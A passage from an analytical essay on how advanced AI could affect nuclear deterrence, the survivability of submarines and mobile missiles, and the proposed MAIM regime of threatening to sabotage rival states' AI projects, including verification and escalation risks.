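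A better reason for caution is that, according to the Belfer Center summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy, had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and were slow to adapt. But this doesn't show that today's submarines are equally exposed. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for including American submarines in their argument.

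Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger case on the physics. Pimpale's argument requires several detection methods to work much better than they do now, over whole oceans and against an enemy trying to defeat them. American submarines seem likely to remain safe for a long time. Chinese submarines are probably noisier and have less room to hide, so China has more reason to worry.

### Finding mobile launchers

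Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath camouflage nets. But in peacetime most of these trucks are in garrisons that satellites can see. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack "out of the blue" is the easiest to carry out, because the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea.

Once the launchers disperse, the attacker has to find them and hit them before they move. A truck travelling at 40 km/h could be up to 7 km from where a satellite last detected it after 10 minutes, and up to 20 km away after half an hour, which makes the area it could be in nine times larger. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear weapons, which quickly uses up its arsenal.

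AI is well suited to reducing the search area. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes how radar satellites, which work at night and through clouds, can find an object that optical satellites then identify. In 1991, by contrast, the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles.

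Lieber and Press tested the idea by analysing how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover. They found that North Korean launchers had few places to hide. In a footnote, they conceded that the result couldn't be applied directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

Many of the countermeasures are simple. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area where it could be. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, found that space-based radar is vulnerable to several cheap or already available countermeasures, and concluded that it is unlikely to meaningfully threaten the survival of mobile missiles. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, likewise expects countermeasures to keep the missiles survivable in the near future. In a war, a defender could also shoot down the satellites,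 though this would be very provocative.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side that is hiding as much as the side that is looking. Lonergan summarises his idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective. For example, software could plan the movements of launchers and decoys together so that the decoys produce the patterns a rival's detection system was trained to recognise. A defender could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data a rival uses to train its models.

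Deception doesn't have to work as often as detection does. If a country hides 100 launchers among 900 convincing decoys, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to destroy all 1,000, while the defender needs only a few of its launchers to survive. The weakness in Geist's argument is that the defender has to know what the attacker's sensors can see. A country with inferior AI may build decoys that fool its own software but not its rival's, and it might not find out until too late. It can reduce this risk by also using unrelated methods, such as tunnels.

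### Intercepting the survivors

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent. Firing four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, but one surviving submarine could launch many more than 11.

Pimpale's plan calls for thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. AI could help them distinguish warheads from decoys, but rivals have a strong incentive to hide what their decoys look like. Rivals can also add missiles and decoys, and whether this costs them less than it costs the other side to add interceptors depends on the cost-exchange ratio discussed in connection with Golden Dome.

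Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to the enemy's coast. A country could also hide weapons near their targets in advance, as Ukraine did when it smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking airfields there in 2025.

### How quickly each side can change

Pimpale and his critics disagree mainly about speed. He accepts that defenders can respond to each of these technologies but thinks an attacker with better AI would develop new ones faster. He estimates that a country could become able to disarm a nuclear state 2 to 5 years after gaining a large enough lead in AI, and thinks only the United States and China could attempt it.

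Nuclear forces change slowly, as the construction of the Columbia-class submarine shows. Generous and colleagues write that defence planning relies on two timescales that used to be compatible, one for building weapons and the other for scientific progress. Between 1994 and 2016, for example, predictions of the structure of complex proteins improved so slowly that at the same rate they would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. A submarine designed to last until late this century could face a detection method that nobody expected when design work began.

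Generous and colleagues count identifying undersea vehicles, like code-breaking, among the problems where AI agents can test ideas with few resources. This seems doubtful for submarines. A program can check an algorithm on old recordings in seconds, but showing that the algorithm works against a quiet submarine in an unfamiliar sea takes ships, a target submarine and time.

The attacker's projects would also be slow. Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments will eventually limit how far AI can speed up research. If testing and construction take up half of a ten-year programme, even instant design would leave five years of work. His forecast for software has already proved too cautious. He expected AI to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but the best models already often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Even with faster programming, though, the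 attacker would still have to launch 100,000 interceptors, and rivals would notice the launches.

Pimpale considers two ways around this. The attacker could disguise its preparations, for example by presenting orbiting weapons as a space data centre, but a single spy could expose the plan. Or it could prepare openly and use its superiority to make the rival give in without a war, which would avoid the risks of a strike but give the rival years to find countermeasures.

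Winter-Levy and Lalwani see a greater danger in improvements that require no new hardware. If AI suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals that the United States already collects, China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. This could create a "window of vulnerability" until China adapted. To exploit it, however, the US president would have to trust software that nobody had tested in a real attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The false report about the Chinese ship is a good reason not to believe such a claim.

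Winter-Levy and Lalwani generally expect nuclear deterrence to survive, because an attacker needs near-certainty at every step, while defenders can often respond with simple technology. They make an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Even then, armed forces would need time to test new systems and change their plans, though Winter-Levy and Lalwani don't claim to know how much.

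A disarming strike on Russia or China by the mid-2030s therefore looks unlikely, though more likely than it would be without AI. Smaller arsenals are in more danger. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen, because the strongest can afford both to protect their own weapons and to threaten their rivals'. North Korea has fewer launchers, less territory to hide them in and less money for countermeasures. But Ludvik points out that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers and have never done so, partly because those countries could also retaliate with conventional weapons.

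### When fear is enough

A state may act as if its nuclear forces were vulnerable even when they are not. Pimpale warns that if major powers come to believe AI will weaken their deterrents, they will have reason to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target each other's AI industries, even before anyone has built the systems they fear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise holds that both technical progress and beliefs about it influence the nuclear risks that countries will accept. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that states will take high-risk steps to keep their ability to strike back if they fear losing it.

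Some of these responses work well. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a country that expands from 100 launchers to 300 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 37 to 5 per cent. But the rival may respond by building more warheads, which gives the first country a new reason to worry. Lieber and Press used the same arithmetic to warn that cutting nuclear arsenals could be destabilising, because a smaller arsenal gives the attacker fewer targets.

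Other responses protect the weapons but make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that a country that fears for its communications may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, and one that fears for its command systems may cut the number of steps needed to retaliate. Both of these changes to command leave fewer chances to catch a false alarm.

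China is the clearest recent example of a state trying to make its arsenal harder to destroy. According to Pimpale, the Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2025 and could reach 1,000 by 2030. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cites an earlier Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China has also invested in warning satellites and large radars that would let it launch sooner. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China was partway through what was arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

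AI is probably not the main reason for this build-up. Satellite images revealed China's three large new silo fields in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Chinese military text Pimpale quotes about launching before enemy warheads arrive dates from 2013. Chinese strategists had worried for years about American missile defence and precise conventional weapons, and statements by American officers added to their worries. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered".

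Russia's case is similar. Its 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing the border. Pimpale interprets this as a move towards launch on warning, but the 2020 version already allowed a nuclear response to reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack, so the new version mainly widens the range of attacks that could trigger a response. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether its forces would launch before the first explosion.

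These cases support the argument that states respond to threats to their arsenals well before those threats are decisive. They are weak evidence about AI, because the same governments had other reasons to act and seldom explain their choices in full. AI makes the older fears harder to settle, since China can't easily tell how well American software finds its launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise governments to be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon that they must be first to build. A rival that believes this description may prepare for a disarming strike that nobody is planning.

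Countries with small arsenals face the most pressure to launch early. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes the concern that they will "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the chance to use their weapons. In September 2022, North Korea passed a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. It was probably responding to South Korea's open plans to target its leaders in a war, a threat that doesn't require advanced AI. Better AI for finding those leaders would give North Korea another reason to launch early.

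## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A state that fears a rival's AI project could attack it at once, or it could try to deter the rival from going too far by threatening to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime based on such threats and named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

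### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and his co-authors are concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about it arising through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Rivals have a reason to stop a state's superintelligence project because that state might use sole control of the technology to dominate them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

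The threatened response is a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

- espionage, to find out how far a project has got;
- covert sabotage that slows the project without revealing who did it;
- open cyberattacks on data centres and the infrastructure that supports them;
- physical attacks on data centres;
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps are meant to give the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two are keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and staying competitive in AI.

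The paper makes both a prediction and a recommendation, which its critics have had to separate. It predicts that MAIM is already the default, because large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, and no great power would let a rival take over. It recommends that states preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it safer by telling each other which projects might provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States should also learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, avoid fortifying their AI industries in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and eventually allow inspections.

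### Where MAIM belongs among the postures

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, describes MAIM as preemption, in contrast to the nuclear retaliation behind MAD. Strictly speaking, MAIM is prevention, because preemption requires an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence is itself an imminent threat to survival, but that is a very loose use of "imminent".

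Under MAIM, a state threatens a preventive attack to achieve deterrence by denial. The rival is meant to conclude that it would spend a fortune on a project that others would wreck before it succeeded. Wider hostilities, the top rung of the escalation ladder, would be punishment. When a project is already running, the threat is a form of compellence, because it aims to make the rival stop.

MAIM has little in common with MAD except the name, because it requires each side to be able to strike first and succeed. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of MAD, since Cold War stability came from secure retaliation, not from a standing threat of preemption.

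A threat of pure denial is also rather mild. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, argues that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. So it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. In the inequality from the first section, if success is worth 100, sabotage cuts the chance of success to 0.2 and the loser suffers no other harm, then racing is worth 20, more than the 10 from holding back. If the project also costs 15, racing is worth only 5 and the threat works. But AI companies sell their models as they go, so the net cost of staying in the race may be small or even negative.

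Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that can't be deterred. The rival would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less alarming research methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These are reasonable arguments for having the option of sabotage, but slowing down an undeterred opponent is not deterrence.

For MAIM to deter, six things have to be true:

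1. States see a rival's lead in AI as a threat to their survival.
2. They can tell in time that a project is dangerous.
3. They can disable it, and the damage lasts.
4. The rival cannot protect it.
5. Retaliation for the sabotage stays limited.
6. Both sides know all this.

### Whether a rival's lead threatens survival

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. They say Russia would not trust American assurances of peaceful use. This is another example of the commitment problem.

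The danger depends on how far ahead the leader gets. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal American models, and that its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on the article that a short delay can become a large gap in ability once research accelerates. If automated research ran at ten times today's pace, for example, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current rate.

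Mazarr doubts such a leap will happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive unevenly, with strong results in some fields and weak ones in biology or strategic decision-making, where cause and effect are harder to work out. Discoveries would still need testing, and new products would need factories. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

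Chinese scepticism about superintelligence may weaken MAIM. A government that does not expect a rival's AI to overwhelm it will not threaten sabotage, so nothing deters the leader. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But it predicts that Chinese awareness will grow, and gives about a 70 per cent probability that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone. The later China comes to believe this, the more likely it is to do so in a panic.

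### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Nuclear deterrence had the advantage of dealing with large objects that take a long time to build, such as China's silo fields. AI data centres are also large and slow to build, but the ideas that make their chips more productive are not.

| | Missile silo | AI data centre | Algorithmic advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a satellite shows | The silo and its construction | The building, its cooling and its power supply | Nothing |
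| What remains hidden | Whether there is a missile inside | What the chips are computing | Whether the advance exists |
| Likely warning | Months or years | Often a year or more | Possibly none |
| How the owner gets a second one | Builds it | Builds it | Copies a file or explains it to a colleague |

An algorithm that halves the computing needed to train a model has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, but it requires no construction that a satellite could photograph. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 for far less than comparable American models cost. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years.

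Arnold sees three further difficulties. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report and officials to digest. Research is spread over at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, many with several sites. And spying to monitor a rival is hard to tell apart from spying to steal a lead, so it may provoke the escalation it is supposed to prevent. A monitoring state might also see a bid for dominance in a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service, or miss a new model design altogether.

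The high stakes make false alarms worse. Suppose a rival project has a probability d of leading to dominance, which would cost the threatened state L. Sabotage would prevent this with probability m and has an expected cost of W, including the cost of any retaliation. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if

d × m × L > W, or equivalently d > W/(mL).

With L = 1,000, m = 0.5 and W = 100, the state attacks as soon as it puts d above 20 per cent, even though there is still an 80 per cent chance at that level that the project is harmless. If dominance would be twice as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. This arithmetic suggests that the "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" the RAND commentary warned of could arise even if both sides are rational.

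Defenders answer that nobody needs to judge AI progress in general, because an intelligence recursion can serve as the red line. Critics object that this line comes too late. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as about the last point at which a rival could react. AI already helps to write code and run experiments at the companies that develop it, and this help is growing step by step, so a rival could approach full automation without visibly crossing a line. This would have the same effect as salami tactics, even if nobody intended it. The essay adds that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that later refinements can make a finished model considerably more capable. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement from outside the company.

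The disagreement about speed is factual, but nobody can settle it yet. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If a government needed three months to detect a recursion and decide what to do, it could intervene in one that took a year, but not in one that took six weeks. Detection is also difficult because a recursion might not need a new building or even use noticeably more electricity, since thousands of AI researchers could run on the same chips that serve customers during the day.

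Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO airspace. These examples are less reassuring than they seem because the uncertainty in both is about how the defender would respond, and everyone would notice the blackout or the intrusion. The two sides might disagree about whether a recursion had happened at all.

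### What inspectors could verify

Inspections might replace some of this guesswork, and according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. The state could instead make a threat unrelated to AI, but governments usually resist that kind of blackmail.

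*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines what an agreement could achieve if both sides wanted one. Its test case would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on specified chips. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Cryptographic methods might let the chips attest to how they had been used without revealing the details of the training.

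A scheme like this could show that a very large run was under way, or that all declared chips were accounted for. It would reveal much less about the quality of the algorithms. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run just under a fixed limit would achieve nine times as much after two years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. A rule about training would also miss a recursion that mainly ran existing models as researchers.

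Secrecy is a less technical obstacle to verification. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. He argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Better software for analysing data-centre records would detect more cheating, but it would also reveal more of the owner's secrets, so the owner would want to hand over fewer records.

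His historical parallel is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. An AI agreement might similarly cover giant training runs and leave out algorithms.

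Daley says that verification can't create an interest in restraint. It is therefore easiest to agree on when MAIM is least necessary. If both sides expect any lead to be temporary, each may value early warning enough to accept some monitoring. But a leader that expects a permanent monopoly has no reason to give its rivals warning.

MIRI's essay proposes moving the red line to an earlier point, based on things that are easier to count, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would make monitoring easier and give states more time to respond. However, states would have to give up or delay much of the benefit of advanced AI, including uses that threaten nobody. The essay presents the earlier red line as a change of purpose, from steering the development of advanced AI to preventing it.

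### Disabling a project, and for how long

Iranian drone strikes in early March 2026 provided the first real evidence about attacks on commercial data centres. Drones directly hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, even though the UAE was shooting down most drones at the time. Another drone damaged a third AWS facility, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. Fortune (2026) reported structural and electrical damage, with further damage from the water used to put out fires. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

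AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). Six months later, in mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE (Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026)). AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that others can take over if one fails. But the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what this design could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

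So a few cheap weapons put expensive buildings out of use for at least half a year. Yet *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data had kept it only in the wrecked facilities. A developer of advanced AI would presumably keep copies of its model weights in several places, so an attack on a building would destroy computing capacity but not the model.

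Training a new model is harder to move to another site than a bank's records, because it needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together and few sites have that many to spare. The first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, in Abilene, Texas, was planned to use about 1.2 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Losing a site of that size could delay a project for much longer than the attacks in the Gulf disrupted banks.

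The small number of such sites helps to explain how two seemingly contradictory claims may both be right. Hendrycks and Khoja think states are clearly able to sabotage leading AI projects, while Mazarr and his RAND colleagues say that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Interrupting one training run may take an attack on a single campus, whereas stopping a country's AI programme means attacking hundreds of places repeatedly, as they recover. Distance would probably also make a site in Texas harder for China to attack than the Gulf sites were for Iran, which had them within range of its cheap drones.

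Cyber sabotage avoids the problem of range but may achieve less. Developers track a model's performance during training and regularly save copies, so they can go back to the last good one. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days but still kept the training going more than 90 per cent of the time. MIRI's essay notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that AI hardware is more varied and spread among more owners. Delaney suggests that a government might also hesitate to trust its models with military work if it suspected that a rival had secretly tampered with them, even if the rival had only claimed to have done so.

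All this makes delay a more realistic aim than prevention. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and attacks waste three of every six months. The project still finishes, but it takes 24 months. If both sides sabotage each other equally, they both slow down and the leader stays ahead. MIRI's essay reports that this often happened in a small number of tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese teams kept damaging each other's projects without stopping them. A year's delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make the technology safer.

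### Whether the rival can protect its project

Data centres for advanced AI are large and give off a lot of heat, so Hendrycks and Khoja think they would be hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They accept that a state could reduce these weaknesses, but only by spending a lot of time and money that would otherwise go towards staying ahead.

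Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that the weakness will last. Developers might learn to train models across many smaller sites, or a government might take over a project and move it to a defensible site. The attacks in the Gulf have already prompted the UAE to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A distant observer would struggle to tell whether a data centre had been moved underground to protect a cloud service from drones or a secret AI project from sabotage.

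In the threshold formula, protection lowers m, the chance of successful sabotage. If m falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the attacker has to be 50 per cent sure that the project is dangerous to justify an attack, up from 20 per cent. That reduces the risk of an attack on weak evidence but gives the rival more freedom to race. As with Rideout, the attacker may also strike before the protection is finished, while m is still high.

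MAIM's answer is that states should agree to stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, this could mean that a country that prefers MAIM to an all-out race deliberately stops short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch its projects and disable them without missiles. It's hard to see how to do this safely. A weakness left open for Chinese intelligence is also open to criminals and other states, and a thief who copies the weights gains the capability that MAIM is meant to keep from terrorists. Leaving the buildings exposed while protecting the weights would be safer, but then rivals' mildest remaining options would be high on the escalation ladder. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy instead favors hardening and accepts the alarm it may cause.

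Mazarr and his colleagues point out that speed could also protect a state from sabotage. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block any attack, so the threat of sabotage could encourage a rival to rush through the last and most dangerous stage of development.

### Whether retaliation stays limited

A threat to sabotage is believable only if the saboteur could accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM's biggest problem is that the target can deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. A missile attack on American soil would be riskier still, and AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that the United States might interpret a strike on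 it as a larger attack than China intended.

Retaliation raises W, with the following effect on the evidence a state needs before it attacks.

| Chance that sabotage works (m) | Expected cost of attacking (W) | How sure the attacker must be that the project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 400 | It never attacks |

MAIM can therefore work only if the difficulty and reliability of sabotage fall within a fairly narrow range. States will attack on thin evidence if sabotage is easy and effective, but the threat is empty if sabotage is difficult and unreliable. Nuclear retaliation had no equivalent problem, because a state that waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory could be almost certain it was under attack.

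The ladder is meant to ease this dilemma by starting with steps too small to provoke a war. Early sabotage would show that the attacker was serious and leave time for talks. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. But an attack meant to send a message works only if the target knows who sent it. If a training run fails and nobody claims responsibility, the developer may blame faulty hardware or the wrong country. The attacker can privately admit what it did, but it then loses the protection of secrecy.

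Law and custom also favour the target, because training a model is a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data centre is an armed attack. The RAND commentary called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits a bid for total dominance much better, and that norms can change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that norms will change, but a government that relied on this argument before others accepted it would look like the aggressor.

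Iran's attacks on AWS show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as military targets. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. By selling computing to armed forces, companies have made it easier to argue that their data centres are military targets. Putting the data centres in remote places would reduce deaths but would not weaken that argument. The attacks reveal little about how a target would respond in peacetime, because Iran was already at war with the United States.

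Private companies further complicate the American response, because they decide how to develop AI but the government would have to decide whether to go to war over an attack on them. Delaney estimates that there is about a 60 per cent chance the United States would back down if China carried out effective sabotage. He argues that the American public cares little about strategic dominance but would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. Backing down would be easier still if China agreed to limit its own projects, or if the White House could present a slowdown as its own decision, made for safety reasons. But giving in might look weak, and American officials could dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

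### Whether both sides know the rules

If MAIM were already the default, governments would probably talk about it. In its essay, MIRI asks why, apart from export controls on chips, there has been no sign of threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. Mazarr similarly finds that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in these terms. The American and Chinese leaders have discussed human control of weapons and a channel for AI incidents, neither of which involves threatening each other's data centres.

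Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services routinely spy on rival AI projects, and that cyber forces prepare to attack important networks without needing a special reason. That is probably true, but it supports only the more modest claim that both countries are acquiring the means for sabotage. Deterrence also requires the other side to know what would trigger an attack, and it can't learn that from secret preparations. A government that discovers hidden access to its AI companies may conclude that an attack is coming whatever it does.

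Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if MAIM had never been proposed, and countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing from the leaders. This is a fair point, and talks about red lines and inspections would be worth having in any case. But the objection to adopting MAIM as a policy still holds, because a declared readiness to attack gives each side a new reason to expect an attack, and the commitment to stay vulnerable leaves each side less able to cope with one.

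Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be disempowered, a 60 per cent chance that it will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. These are one researcher's judgements. He multiplies them to get about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But the chance of that delay is the product of his first two estimates, 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the sabotage works and the United States also backs down. His estimates therefore imply a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage and the United States carries on anyway, an outcome that has the risks of MAIM without its main benefit.

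Delaney thinks that whether MAIM would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks a rushed project would almost certainly go wrong may accept some risk of war to slow it down, while someone who thinks the technical problems are manageable will find that risk much too high. Both have reason to support research on verification, since it would make a negotiated slowdown possible without anyone attacking a data centre first.

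## Which posture fits when one or both sides hold nuclear weapons or advanced AI

MAIM concerns rivals like the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Most rivals are less evenly matched. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to threaten Russia with, and North Korea has them but is far poorer than South Korea. The case for punishment, denial or a first strike depends on what each side has.

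In the inequality pG − qC > S, nuclear weapons mainly raise C, the harm that punishment does to the attacker, while AI mainly changes p, the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose G is 100, S is 10, and C is 80 for conventional punishment and 2,000 for nuclear punishment. To deter the attack, the defender has to convince the attacker that q, the chance of punishment, is at least (pG − S)/C, which is (100p − 10)/80 for conventional punishment and (100p − 10)/2,000 for nuclear punishment.

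| Chance that the attack succeeds (p) | Chance of conventional punishment needed to deter | Chance of nuclear punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 4% |

If better AI raises p from 0.6 to 0.9, a defender with only conventional weapons can hardly deter the attack by punishment, because even certain punishment would barely be enough. A nuclear-armed defender can still deter it if the attacker sees a 4 per cent chance of retaliation, up from 2.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the contrast holds whenever nuclear punishment would harm the attacker far more than the attack could benefit it.

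### Five pairings

The table below simplifies by treating nuclear weapons and advanced AI as things a state either has or lacks, when the strength of both varies by degree. AI strength depends on a country's models, chips and data, and on how well its armed forces turn software into weapons. Nuclear strength depends partly on survivability, since 20 warheads on launchers that satellites can follow protect a state much less than 200 at sea. A pair of rivals can therefore move gradually from one row to another. "Striking first" covers both preemption and prevention.

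| Pairing and side | Punishment | Denial | Striking first | What would tip the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold both: each side | Believable against all-out attack, weak against small attacks | Best answer to limited attacks | Not believable against nuclear forces | Fear that the other side can soon disarm it |
| Both nuclear, one leads in AI: leader | Believable against all-out attack | Strong | Tempting if a disarming strike looks possible | How sure it is of finding every weapon |
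| Both nuclear, one leads in AI: laggard | Believable while its arsenal can survive | Weak | Sabotage of AI projects, if early | How soon it expects to lose its deterrent |
| One nuclear, the other with a stronger AI-enabled army: nuclear state | Believable when its survival is at stake | Weak | Nuclear first use if it is losing | A threat to the regime |
| One nuclear, the other with a stronger AI-enabled army: other state | Conventional only | Strong | Possible but very risky | Whether war has already begun |
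| One holds both, the other neither: stronger state | Believable, mostly conventional | Strong | Available and believable | The harm the weaker state can do to bases and allies |
| One holds both, the other neither: weaker state | Limited | Limited | Rarely worthwhile | Whether a bomb seems within reach |
| Neither is nuclear: each side | Moderate | Usually the best choice | Available | Hope of a quick victory |

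### Both sides hold both

The United States and China can each punish an all-out attack so severely that even a small chance of retaliation should deter it. Neither can count on disarming the other, so each has to rely largely on denial against smaller attacks. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises American strategy as calling for a strong denial defence along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

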